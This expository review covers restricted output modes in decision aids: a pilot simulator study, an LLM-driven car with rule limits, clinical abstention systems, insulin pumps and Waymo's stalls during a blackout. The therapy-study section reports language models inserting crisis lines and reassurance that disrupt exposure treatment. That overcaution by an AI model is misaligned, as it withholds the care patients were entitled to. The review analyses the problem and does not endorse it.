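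Psychologists call this *change blindness*, the failure to notice a visible change, often because something else happens at the same moment. Much happens at once in an emergency, and the deterioration that triggers protocol mode is also likely to set off other alarms. Staff could easily miss a small label changing from "routine" to "protocol". In the main experiment, participants both saw and heard a message before the target-recognition system started. This is probably a better model for a ward, although a spoken message has to compete with other sounds.

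Leaving the user to infer a change from the machine's behaviour is worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could fall without warning. The aid's reliability started at either 75% or 90%, then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%. In the middle and later parts of the session, people needed a larger drop to notice the problem if the aid had started at 90%.

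Even careful users are slow to notice when an aid becomes less reliable, because a few extra errors can occur by chance. An aid that falls from 90% to 80% reliability makes an average of four errors in 20 decisions instead of two, but an aid still at 90% will make four or more about 13% of the time. A good aid also gives people fewer errors to learn from. This supports an explicit trigger that restricts or labels the output as soon as a data check fails, because staff cannot be expected to detect a drop in quality from the advice alone while a patient is getting worse.

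### Advice under time pressure

Shorter lists are usually justified as a way to save time. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested advice on where to land when a flight can't reach its destination, a decision in which time can matter a great deal. Thirty-two professional pilots, mostly first officers with a median of 2,500 flying hours, each flew three scenarios alone in an Airbus A320 simulator.

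The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. Every group had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runway conditions, flying time and remaining fuel. The baseline group had only this table. *Continuous support* coloured possible problems yellow or red, both in normal flight and after an emergency began, but never recommended an airport. The recommendation version recommended up to three airports once the pilot had selected the type of emergency. The fourth version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. A hand-tuned formula produced the recommendations, so the experiment did not involve a learned model.

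In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but had no information about traffic. Many other aircraft would also be heading for Hanover, which had filled up in the real incident the scenario was based on. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as relying too much on the system if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

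| Version | Normal flight | Emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No support | Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No support | Up to three recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Hints | Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Hints | Up to three recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots in the recommendation group were significantly more likely to make the error than those in the baseline group. They were six times as likely to make it, although with so few pilots the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the baseline. The hint and recommendation groups differed by only two pilots, which is too few to show that hints are safer than recommendations.

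Still, the pilots' reasoning makes the result more convincing. Three pilots in the recommendation group ignored the software's suggestions and generated their own options, and two of them were the ones who thought of the traffic. People working from a short list can miss what its author left out. The same could happen with a hospital protocol that doesn't mention a patient's unusual condition, even if every step in it is sound.

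Hints could also mislead pilots. The software coloured slightly wet runways red at several airports, including Berlin, which was otherwise a good choice. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same runway reports and dismissed them, but many in the other groups found the colour hard to ignore even when they considered the runway acceptable. Alert-only mode therefore still influences choices, because a warning about one option makes the others look better.

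#### Whether recommendations save time

In the second and most urgent scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich. Nearly every pilot chose Casablanca, the closest airport. Pilots with recommendations alone decided no faster than those with only the table. Under severe time pressure, the pilots narrowed the choice themselves and mainly checked the nearest airport, so the software helped little.

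Pilots who received hints before the emergency and a recommendation during it decided 82 seconds faster than those who received only the recommendation. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). It probably arose because many of the pilots with hints had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without hints had to check the recommendation before they could accept it, which took up the time it might have saved.

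In a less urgent scenario, an engine failure near Geneva, participants decided 85 to 119 seconds faster with the three types of support than with the table alone. The 85-second difference, for recommendations only, was again just short of significance. In the Hamburg scenario, where time was not critical, decision times did not differ.

These results weaken the claim that a single instruction saves time because it is quicker to read. A nurse may read one protocol step in five seconds and then spend a minute deciding whether it suits the patient. The instruction saves time only if the nurse trusts it without checking or has already thought about the patient. Trusting it without checking invites automation bias, so it is better for the nurse to have thought about the patient beforehand. The routine mode can therefore also prepare staff for restricted output by showing them information while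 the patient is stable.

The combined version is the closest of the four to graduated operating modes, because its output changed when danger arose. However, the pilot had to make the change, and the software then added recommendations instead of removing options. It was also vulnerable to interruption, because pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine before choosing an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved and part of their preparation was out of date.

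In the interviews that followed, pilots disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured hints, though several objected to particular ones. Thirty of the 32 said the main benefit was a quick overview of the information, which even the baseline version provided. Some suggested that the software should only mark each airport as suitable or unsuitable, or show its recommendation after the pilot had reached a decision.

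Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool for pathologists that similarly restricts its output. It marks regions of an image that may contain a tumour but doesn't show the estimated probability for each one. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, so it also marks more regions that have none. If the pathologist finds no tumour in the marked regions, they can be fairly confident that the rest of the image has none either.

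The simulation had limits. Participants worked alone, whereas airline crews normally work in pairs, and a second pilot might have remembered the traffic at Hanover. Participants also lacked some of their usual maps and calculation tools, and they knew that an emergency was coming.

### How large a direct test would have to be

A direct test would have to give some staff a restricted display in high-risk cases and others the full ranking. This would be hard to do in the illustrative ward described earlier. Suppose the restriction lowers the probability of serious harm in high-risk cases from 6% to 1%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 210 high-risk cases under each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If only 2% of the ward's cases are high-risk, the trial would have to include about 21,000 patients.

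Researchers could reach that number faster with a simulator that presents only emergencies. But participants would then expect trouble every time, and the trial would provide no evidence about false restrictions or about whether staff stop noticing the mode during long quiet periods. Either way, smaller effects would take too many cases to detect. Detecting the ward's break-even reduction, from 6% to about 5.7%, would require nearly 100,000 high-risk cases under each design.

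## Tests of AI models under restricted outputs

Tests that measure only a model's outputs don't need nurses or pilots, so researchers can run cases that are too rare or too dangerous to stage with people. The tests so far give good reasons to enforce restrictions in code instead of in a prompt, and to distrust any trigger that relies on a model's own confidence. They provide weaker evidence that restricting a model reduces harm, because most changed several things at once or had no unrestricted version for comparison.

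### A driving system with a restricted language model

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system in which a language model picks a car's next manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes. The model is surrounded by hand-written rules that depend on the danger from nearby traffic. This makes the system one of the closest matches to graduated operating modes among systems with a learned model.

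The system gives every vehicle a *risk field*, an area of road around it that represents the danger of a collision. The risk from another vehicle is the area where the two fields overlap, divided by the area of the rear vehicle's field. If the fields overlap by 60 m² and the rear vehicle's field covers 75 m², the risk is 0.8. The trigger is the larger of the risks from the vehicles in front and behind, with a threshold of 0.75.

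At 0.75 or above, the system works through three steps:

1. It compares the scene with those in its memory. If one matches exactly and has a validated action, the car performs that action without consulting the language model.
2. If only part of the scene matches, such as a blocked lane ahead, the rules cut the options to a safe subset and the model chooses from it.
3. If nothing matches, the model receives a prompt that lists the risks and asks for a conservative action.

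Below 0.75, in the low-risk mode, the model is less restricted and can follow the user's preferred driving style. But if the risk on one side is too high, code removes lane changes to that side from the model's options. The trigger doesn't cover vehicles alongside, so without this rule the model could cause a crash by changing lanes when the road ahead and behind is clear.

The restriction is weakest in step 3, when the scene is both dangerous and unfamiliar. The design then relies mainly on a prompt, although the architecture also includes a safety check on the model's proposals. The single threshold has no hysteresis, so the mode could change every second if the risk hovers around 0.75.

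RESPOND derives some of its permitted actions from experience. After a collision during a lane change, it records that move as unsafe in similar scenes and adds a mirrored record for the other side. It needed six collisions to build its memory, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

#### Collisions and speed

Chen and colleagues ran 30-second episodes in a highway simulator, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made one decision per second. They compared RESPOND with GRAD, which was trained on 600,000 episodes, and DiLu, a language-model driver that stores its experience as text. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision.

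| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 69% | 47% | 10% |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% |
| RESPOND without its memory | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| RESPOND | 100% | 80% | 70% |

RESPOND did best in every setting, but without its memory it did no better than DiLu. Removing the memory also seems to disable most of the rules, which apply once part of a scene has matched. The figures therefore don't separate the benefit of restricting the model from the benefit of remembering past crashes.

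The number of episodes is also unclear. RESPOND's results are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 episodes per setting. If there were only 20, a system that crashes in 14% of episodes would still complete all of them without a crash about 5% of the time.

A more direct test removed only the rules. Without them, the language model attempted unsafe lane changes in 20–30% of high-risk cases and took twice as long to respond. The rules were clearly blocking some unsafe lane changes, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the attempts would have ended in a collision.

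The standard version averaged 16.9 m/s and avoided a collision in every episode. A version that had learned a sporty style from 20 steps of human feedback averaged 19.4 m/s but avoided a collision in only 80% of episodes. The sporty style applied only in the low-risk mode, and the high-risk rules stayed the same. At the higher speed, the car probably sometimes switched to the stricter mode too late to avoid a collision. A Simplex monitor prevents this by switching while the safe controller can still recover, but a fixed risk threshold doesn't guarantee that the switch happens in time.

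Chen and colleagues also tried RESPOND on 53 lane changes from recordings of German motorways. Human experts judged its proposed action safer than the driver's in 45 cases (84.9%), comparable in five and worse in three. But the researchers had selected scenes in which the driver's lane change left less than four seconds to a collision with the vehicle behind, so almost any other action might have looked safer. The experts also judged each proposed action without seeing its consequences.

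### Withholding advice in medicine

A driving system always has to choose some manoeuvre, but a medical system can decline to answer. Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, specified when a system should do so for antibiotics that doctors prescribe before laboratory results identify the infection. Their system is conventional software with hand-written rules. It either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains for one of five reasons:

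- Required information is missing.
- The patient has a risk that the rules can't assess.
- The inputs activate rules that conflict.
- The case is on a list of exclusions.
- Doubt remains even though the other conditions allow a recommendation.

A nurse who reads "no recommendation: allergy history missing" knows what to find out.

Gárate and colleagues describe a system in which one set of rules proposes an antibiotic and a second set determines whether the system may recommend it. The second set can block a drug that acts on many kinds of bacteria when a narrower one would be enough. They propose testing both sets on a fixed collection of invented cases, each with an expected output. They report no results and describe this kind of test as necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

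The tests count abstaining as correct whenever the rules require it, which could hide harm. Doctors prescribe these antibiotics early because waiting is dangerous, but that is also when information is most likely to be missing. If the system abstains for a patient with a life-threatening infection, the doctor still has to choose a drug. Chow's rule, by contrast, penalizes every refusal.

#### Screening out questions about doses

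In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) describe a diagnostic aid for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs a small language model on a laptop without internet access. They considered a wrong drug dose the most harmful output the aid could give, so ordinary code checks the clinician's text before the model starts and refuses five kinds of request, including those for children's doses, sedative doses and lethal doses.

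The screen refuses an input only if it detects signs of both a request and a hazard. Mentioning a drug and a quantity is not enough for a refusal, because a clinician might write that the patient has already had 500 mg of an antibiotic, which is useful history. The screen correctly refused nine of 21 held-out test inputs and correctly passed the other twelve.

That sample is too small to establish much. A screen that missed 28% of dosing requests would still catch all nine about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly refused 22% of legitimate inputs would pass all twelve about as often. To show with 95% confidence that the screen misses fewer than 1% of dosing requests, the team would need to test about 300 of them without a miss. Those requests would also need to include misspellings, slang and other languages, because the screen works by matching words.

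A screen on questions also can't stop the model from including an unrequested dose in its answer to a permitted question. Preventing this would require a second check on the answer.

Aletheia also restricts its output in stages, based on how much information the clinician has entered rather than how much danger the patient is in. At first it mainly asks follow-up questions, then it suggests investigations, and it offers a likely diagnosis only after it has test results. Walusimbi and colleagues argue that this limits the harm from confident errors, since the model's probabilities were least reliable for critical cases.

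But the second stage relies on the model to suggest investigations, which was the task it did worst. Its suggestions matched the reference answers only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for its initial diagnoses. These figures are rough because the scoring was strict and the diagnostic test had only ten cases.

### Limits in code and limits in a prompt

Walusimbi and colleagues used code for Aletheia's screen because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Code is also much easier to test. The screen takes text and returns either "refuse" or "pass", so a tester can run thousands of inputs through it without loading the model. The same input always gives the same result. If the team retrains or replaces the model, the earlier results still hold because the screen hasn't changed.

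A tester can't test a limit in a prompt separately from the model. If the prompt contains the instruction "never give a dose", the only test is to ask the whole system for doses and count how often it gives one. The result applies only to that model, prompt and settings. A new version of the model, a longer conversation or a change elsewhere in the prompt could alter the result, so the tester has to repeat the test.

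The argument is convincing, but Walusimbi and colleagues did not test a version that relied on a prompt alone. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some indirect support. It tested how four models applied a confidence threshold stated in their instructions. On a scale where 1 means a model treats its confidence and the threshold as directly comparable, the models ranged from 0.66 to 1.80. The same written rule can therefore produce different restrictions in different models.

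Code can block a forbidden output only if someone has defined it precisely enough for a program to recognise. This is easy for a lane change, harder for a dose in free text, and harder still for false reassurance, which depends on the patient's situation as well as the words.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes the apparent advantage of such training largely to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A system that makes this decision outside the model may therefore perform nearly as well. Training can also make a model cautious when it doesn't need to be.

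### Therapy responses that worsened with severity

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) looks for misplaced caution in psychotherapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who tells them they are safe, or turns their attention to the room, interrupts the treatment.

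Four language models wrote the therapist's next reply in 250 synthetic scenarios, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had sorted into four levels of severity. Three AI judges (GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) then scored each reply on six measures, making about 3,000 judgements in total. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for therapeutic appropriateness, meaning how well a reply matched what a therapist following the protocol would provide.

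| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The drop in scores from distress to near crisis is better evidence than the scores for imminent risk, which are the most dramatic but come from only six scenarios. The paper also reports Sonnet's score for imminent risk as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The drop from distress to near crisis comes from 232 scenarios. Three of the models lost about 20 points, and Sonnet lost five. The replies still acknowledged the patient's distress almost every time, so a test of warmth alone would have missed most of the decline.

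The AI judges disagreed more about appropriateness than about most other measures. Opus gave an average score of 0.52, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. Agreement among the three judges was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus tended to mark down replies that interrupted the exposure, while GPT-5.4 tended to reward supportive ones. Opus's approach fits the treatment protocol better, but no clinicians scored the replies to confirm this.

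#### Safety training or lack of competence

BN and colleagues blame safety training. They think the models learned to calm people and direct them to help, and did so even where it disrupted treatment. A simpler explanation is that crises are difficult and the models handle difficult cases badly.

Some failures look like misplaced caution, such as the 274 flagged cases in which a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services into a controlled exercise. Others look more like incompetence. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a live emergency. It told one patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities at the scene. GPT-OSS-20B produced 20 empty or nearly empty replies.

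How often a model gave reassurance was also a poor predictor of a low score. The phrase "you are safe" appeared in 34% of replies from Sonnet, which scored highest, and in under 2% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, which scored lowest.

A second experiment supports both explanations. The models had to help people challenge an unhelpful thought, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers used 146 exercises and made 29 versions that were more severe by adding statements of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm.

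Sonnet's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.84 in the severe versions, mainly because it added safety messages in 31% of them. Its prompt limited crisis resources to cases of imminent danger. This fits the safety-training explanation and again suggests that a prompt doesn't fully control the output. But a safety check after someone mentions self-harm may be good practice, in which case the lower score would reflect a fault in the test.

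GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 because it often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen's and Gemini's scores barely changed, although both models had done badly in exposure therapy. BN and colleagues describe the pattern as the same in both therapies, but Sonnet held up best in exposure therapy, and Qwen and Gemini held up best in the other.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the same model before and after safety training. If the earlier version also got worse as severity rose, lack of competence would be the better explanation. BN and colleagues did not make this comparison, so safety training is a plausible but unproven cause of some of the failures.

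Whatever the cause, this was not a graduated operating mode, because nobody had chosen a trigger or a set of permitted outputs for exposure therapy. ChatGPT's routing of distressed users to another model is at least a deliberate rule. In one scenario, the protocol required the therapist only to briefly ask the patient to rate their distress. The study didn't test a restricted mode that permitted only protocol questions during exposure, which might well have scored better than the models' own replies.

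### Abstention when conditions change

RESPOND's trigger measures the traffic, but in many designs the language model abstains when its own confidence is below a threshold, as in Chow's rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to use a sample of cases to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers very probably stays below a chosen limit.

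Guarantees of this kind assume that new cases resemble the sample. *Distribution shift* is a change that breaks this assumption, such as a new disease, a different group of patients, or possibly an emergency.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence thresholds work after such changes. Their models picked an answer from a list, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a message to a bank. The researchers set a threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. They tested three separately trained versions of each model on nine kinds of changed input, for 27 tests per model.

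The 0.6-billion-parameter model exceeded the error limit in 15 of its 27 tests, and the 4-billion-parameter model exceeded it in five. A better measure of uncertainty, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, reduced these figures to five and three.

A very strict threshold would still have failed on the bank messages, which had 77 possible purposes, and on a set of financial news stories, which had 20 possible topics. On these two sets, 30–60% of the smaller model's most confident answers (the top 5%) were wrong.

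Saeed and colleagues found that an input's distance from earlier ones, used alone, predicted the models' errors little better than chance. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models were confidently wrong about some that looked familiar. Restricting the models whenever an input looked unfamiliar would therefore have limited them on some inputs they could handle and missed some of their errors.

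In one test, they removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers, and their full method still answered about 60% of the time. A model restricted to the steps in a hospital protocol could likewise choose a wrong step when the protocol doesn't include what the patient needs.

When Saeed and colleagues lowered the error limit to 5%, their method never exceeded it on changed inputs, but only because it abstained on nearly all of them. The tests used small models on non-medical tasks, and the larger one usually did better, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

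Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, found a milder problem with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model answered 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. Its median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as a sign that confidence doesn't track the available evidence.

The threshold still worked reasonably well. At one setting, the model answered 54% of the questions instead of 64%, and the error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%. Six frames were probably enough for most of the questions, since the overall error rate rose only from 24% to 27%.

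Confidence can also mislead when conditions haven't changed. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two models gave thousands of answers with at least 95% confidence, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. Withholding the least certain fifth of answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

Results like these are hard to compare across studies. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on how to turn a language model's word probabilities into a decision to abstain, and that small prompt changes can have a larger effect than the one being studied. Still, these results are a good reason to include an environmental trigger, at least as a backup.

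### From outputs to outcomes

A more accurate output can lead to worse results for patients if staff follow it less often. In an invented example, the top treatment in a full ranking is right in 85% of emergencies and the protocol step is right in 95%. Staff follow the ranking 80% of the time but the protocol step only 40% of the time, because it seems too general. When they ignore the advice, they choose correctly 70% of the time. Patients then get the right treatment in 82% of cases with the ranking and 80% with the protocol. A test that scored only the outputs would favour the protocol because it would not measure how often staff follow the advice.

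RESPOND controls its car directly, so no one has to accept its advice, but its results depend on the simulator. At RESPOND's average speed, each episode covers about half a kilometre, and in the densest traffic it crashed in 30% of episodes. Real roads are far less dangerous, so the simulator can help rank driving systems but can't predict how often they would crash. The motorway recordings also showed a flaw that the simulator had not exposed, which is that RESPOND can misjudge the danger from long trucks because it calculates risk from the front of each vehicle.

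BN and colleagues compare synthetic tests to laboratory studies of a new drug, which come before trials in people but can't replace them. Trials of medical chatbots are feasible. Their paper cites one with 210 participants in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.

Walusimbi and colleagues plan a study of Aletheia with at least 500 patient cases in eastern Uganda. People outside the development team will run the study, which matters because two of the developers direct a company that intends to sell the system. It will assess safety, usability and agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. Walusimbi and colleagues don't mention a comparison version without the dosing screen or the stages, so the study might show that Aletheia is safe without showing whether its restrictions are the reason.

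## Records of systems in everyday use

A restriction that causes little trouble in a single test can cause much more when it happens every day, as with insulin pumps, or to hundreds of machines in the same hour, as with driverless taxis. ChatGPT has applied a related kind of switch to conversations since September 2025. Hardly any of the records include a comparison group that used the same system without the restriction, so they show its drawbacks more clearly than its benefits.

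### Insulin pumps that give up automatic control

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin becomes dangerous within hours or days, and too much can make a person lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system reads glucose from a sensor under the skin and adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers.

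The first automated insulin delivery system on the market was the MiniMed 670G, made by the medical device company Medtronic. Its controller was conventional software. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* identifies it as a proportional-integral-derivative algorithm, a standard method that sets the dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

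The pump had three modes:

- *Auto Mode* adjusted the background flow of insulin every five minutes. As Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, explain, users still had to enter their carbohydrates and blood glucose for mealtime doses.
- *Safe Basal* delivered insulin at a fixed rate, which the pump worked out from the person's recent needs. It ignored the sensor and lasted at most 90 minutes.
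- *Manual Mode* followed a schedule of rates that the user and the clinic had programmed in advance.

Most triggers concerned data quality. The pump left Auto Mode if sensor readings stopped, if the user missed a calibration, or if it had been giving its smallest or largest dose for hours, which suggested that something was wrong. Very high glucose that did not come down could also end Auto Mode, which is closer to an environmental trigger.

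The body needs some insulin all the time, so switching the pump off would not have been safe, and the narrower modes had to keep delivering insulin. *Suspend before low* could also stay on in Manual Mode, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. This feature stops insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches a preset low level and restarts it when glucose recovers. A user who lost automatic dosing could therefore keep automatic protection against low glucose, the most immediate danger.

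To stay in Auto Mode, users had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump issued an alert to do so. Someone who slept through the alert could wake up in Manual Mode.

#### How many people stayed in Auto Mode

The trial that led to the pump's approval followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. No participant had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial compared people with their own earlier results, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention trial participants get.

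Ordinary clinics had more trouble. In *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*, Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020) followed people aged 2 to 25 who were starting on the 670G. About half were still using Auto Mode after six months, and 30% had given up the system altogether, according to Healio (2020), a medical news service.

*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports on 71 children using hybrid closed-loop systems, a type that includes the 670G. Their average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% after three months and 63% after six. The standard deviation at six months was 34 percentage points, so some children must have used automatic mode nearly all the time while others hardly used it. Six children gave up automatic mode within six months, and four more stopped using the system later.

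These percentages combine cases where the pump left automatic mode by itself with cases where the child's family turned it off. The two are probably related, since a pump that keeps requiring finger-pricks gives people a reason to turn the feature off, but the averages don't show how much of the decline came from each.

By a rough calculation, abandoning Auto Mode does more harm than any single exit from it. The adolescents in the approval trial gained about 1.7 hours a day in the target range. If that gain were spread evenly over the day, two hours outside Auto Mode would reduce time in range by about 8.5 minutes. A teenager who stops using Auto Mode because of such exits loses the full 1.7 hours every day, or about 620 hours a year. A designer who counted only the minutes lost in each false restriction would badly underestimate the harm.

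#### Whether fewer exits made later pumps less safe

Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021 and kept its algorithm in the 770G pump. The 780G changed more, adding an adjustable glucose target and automatic correction doses. The FLAIR trial compared the 780G's algorithm with the 670G in adolescents and young adults. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the newer algorithm kept glucose in range for longer and issued fewer alerts, while time spent with low glucose was similar.

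People also seem to stay in automatic mode more, at least at first. *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life* describes 28 children who switched to the 780G. Two days after they had settled into automatic mode, it was running 99.82% of the time. That is far above the Australian figures, but the comparison is weak because the Australian decline took months and this study was small and had no control group.

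On this evidence, Medtronic could interrupt its users less without exposing them to more low glucose. But the FLAIR result doesn't isolate the effect of fewer exits from automatic mode, because the new algorithm also dosed differently. Better dosing could have hidden a small loss of safety from staying in that mode longer. Severe episodes are also too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a modest increase.

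Larger data sets have their own bias. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022), by Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, most of whom worked for Medtronic, pooled data uploaded by 4,120 users in nine countries. People who stop using the pump upload nothing, so little can be learned from such data about those who stopped because of its restrictions.

### Time limits for handing back a car

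A car that can drive itself only within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, has to hand over control when it reaches the limits of those conditions. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, sets the timing of this handover. The car first issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre* once at least ten seconds have passed since the demand, or immediately after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

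The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 m in ten seconds and then needs another 35 m to stop at 4 m/s², a total of about 200 m. At 130 km/h, the total is about 525 m. A car on a motorway therefore has to recognise the limit of its operating domain about half a kilometre ahead, which is possible for a tunnel on a map but not always for a bank of fog.

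A driverless taxi can continue, send a question to a remote worker, or reach a minimal risk condition by stopping somewhere. Stopping is a good safe state when the car is alone at the roadside, but in traffic it may only move the danger to other people.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

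Waymo's cars are learned systems with hand-written procedures around them, and one of those procedures caused much of the trouble. A car that meets a dark traffic light normally treats it as a four-way stop and proceeds in turn. If the car is uncertain, it requests a remote worker's confirmation that it may go, and waits. Uncertainty therefore triggers the narrower mode, which permits only waiting. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars.

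The main times come from a Waymo (2026) filing to California's regulator and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
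| 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

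The cars kept working for about five hours, until requests came in faster than people could answer them. Reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service, because stopping new rides does not clear cars already stopped in the road.

#### What the company and the city counted

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help, an average of about two per car. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 taxis had stalled, but that number appears to be Waymo's count of stops.

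Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops of at least two minutes had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each stop. Waymo points out that many of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But together the stops still kept cars stationary for at least 53 hours on streets that were already jammed.

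According to the city's records, SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, once holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold.

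The sevenfold rise doesn't measure the cars' effect on traffic. The power cut would have caused jams without them, and frustrated people may have been more likely to complain by phone. City staff, however, were too busy to log everything they saw. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't use its records to separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the power cut. A proper comparison would require a similar power cut without driverless taxis, or at least the location and length of every stop. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for those details.

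The individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals because a car that blocks an ambulance while waiting for an answer creates a new danger, whatever else is happening in the city. The filing does not report whether the delay harmed the patient.

### Many cars stopping at once

Each car's behaviour was reasonable on its own, since waiting a few seconds for a person to confirm that an intersection is clear has almost no downside and might prevent a crash. The problem arose because hundreds of cars met the same trigger on the same afternoon.

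Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, and the chances are independent. On average, about eight cars would need help at once, and more than 17 would be rare. If a power cut raises each car's chance to 30%, about 250 would need help at once. A company that planned its staffing using data from ordinary days would have no warning of this in that data.

A queue then makes each stop longer. In another invented example, remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 50. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest request will take seven and a half minutes to reach a person. Cars that would normally pause for seconds now block the street, although each car behaves as it did before.

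This exposes a weakness in the net-benefit formula, which assigns the same penalty, g, to every false restriction. In a fleet, g rises with the number of cars restricted at the same time, because they compete for the same remote workers and block the same roads. A mode that passes the test for one car can therefore fail it for a fleet of a thousand.

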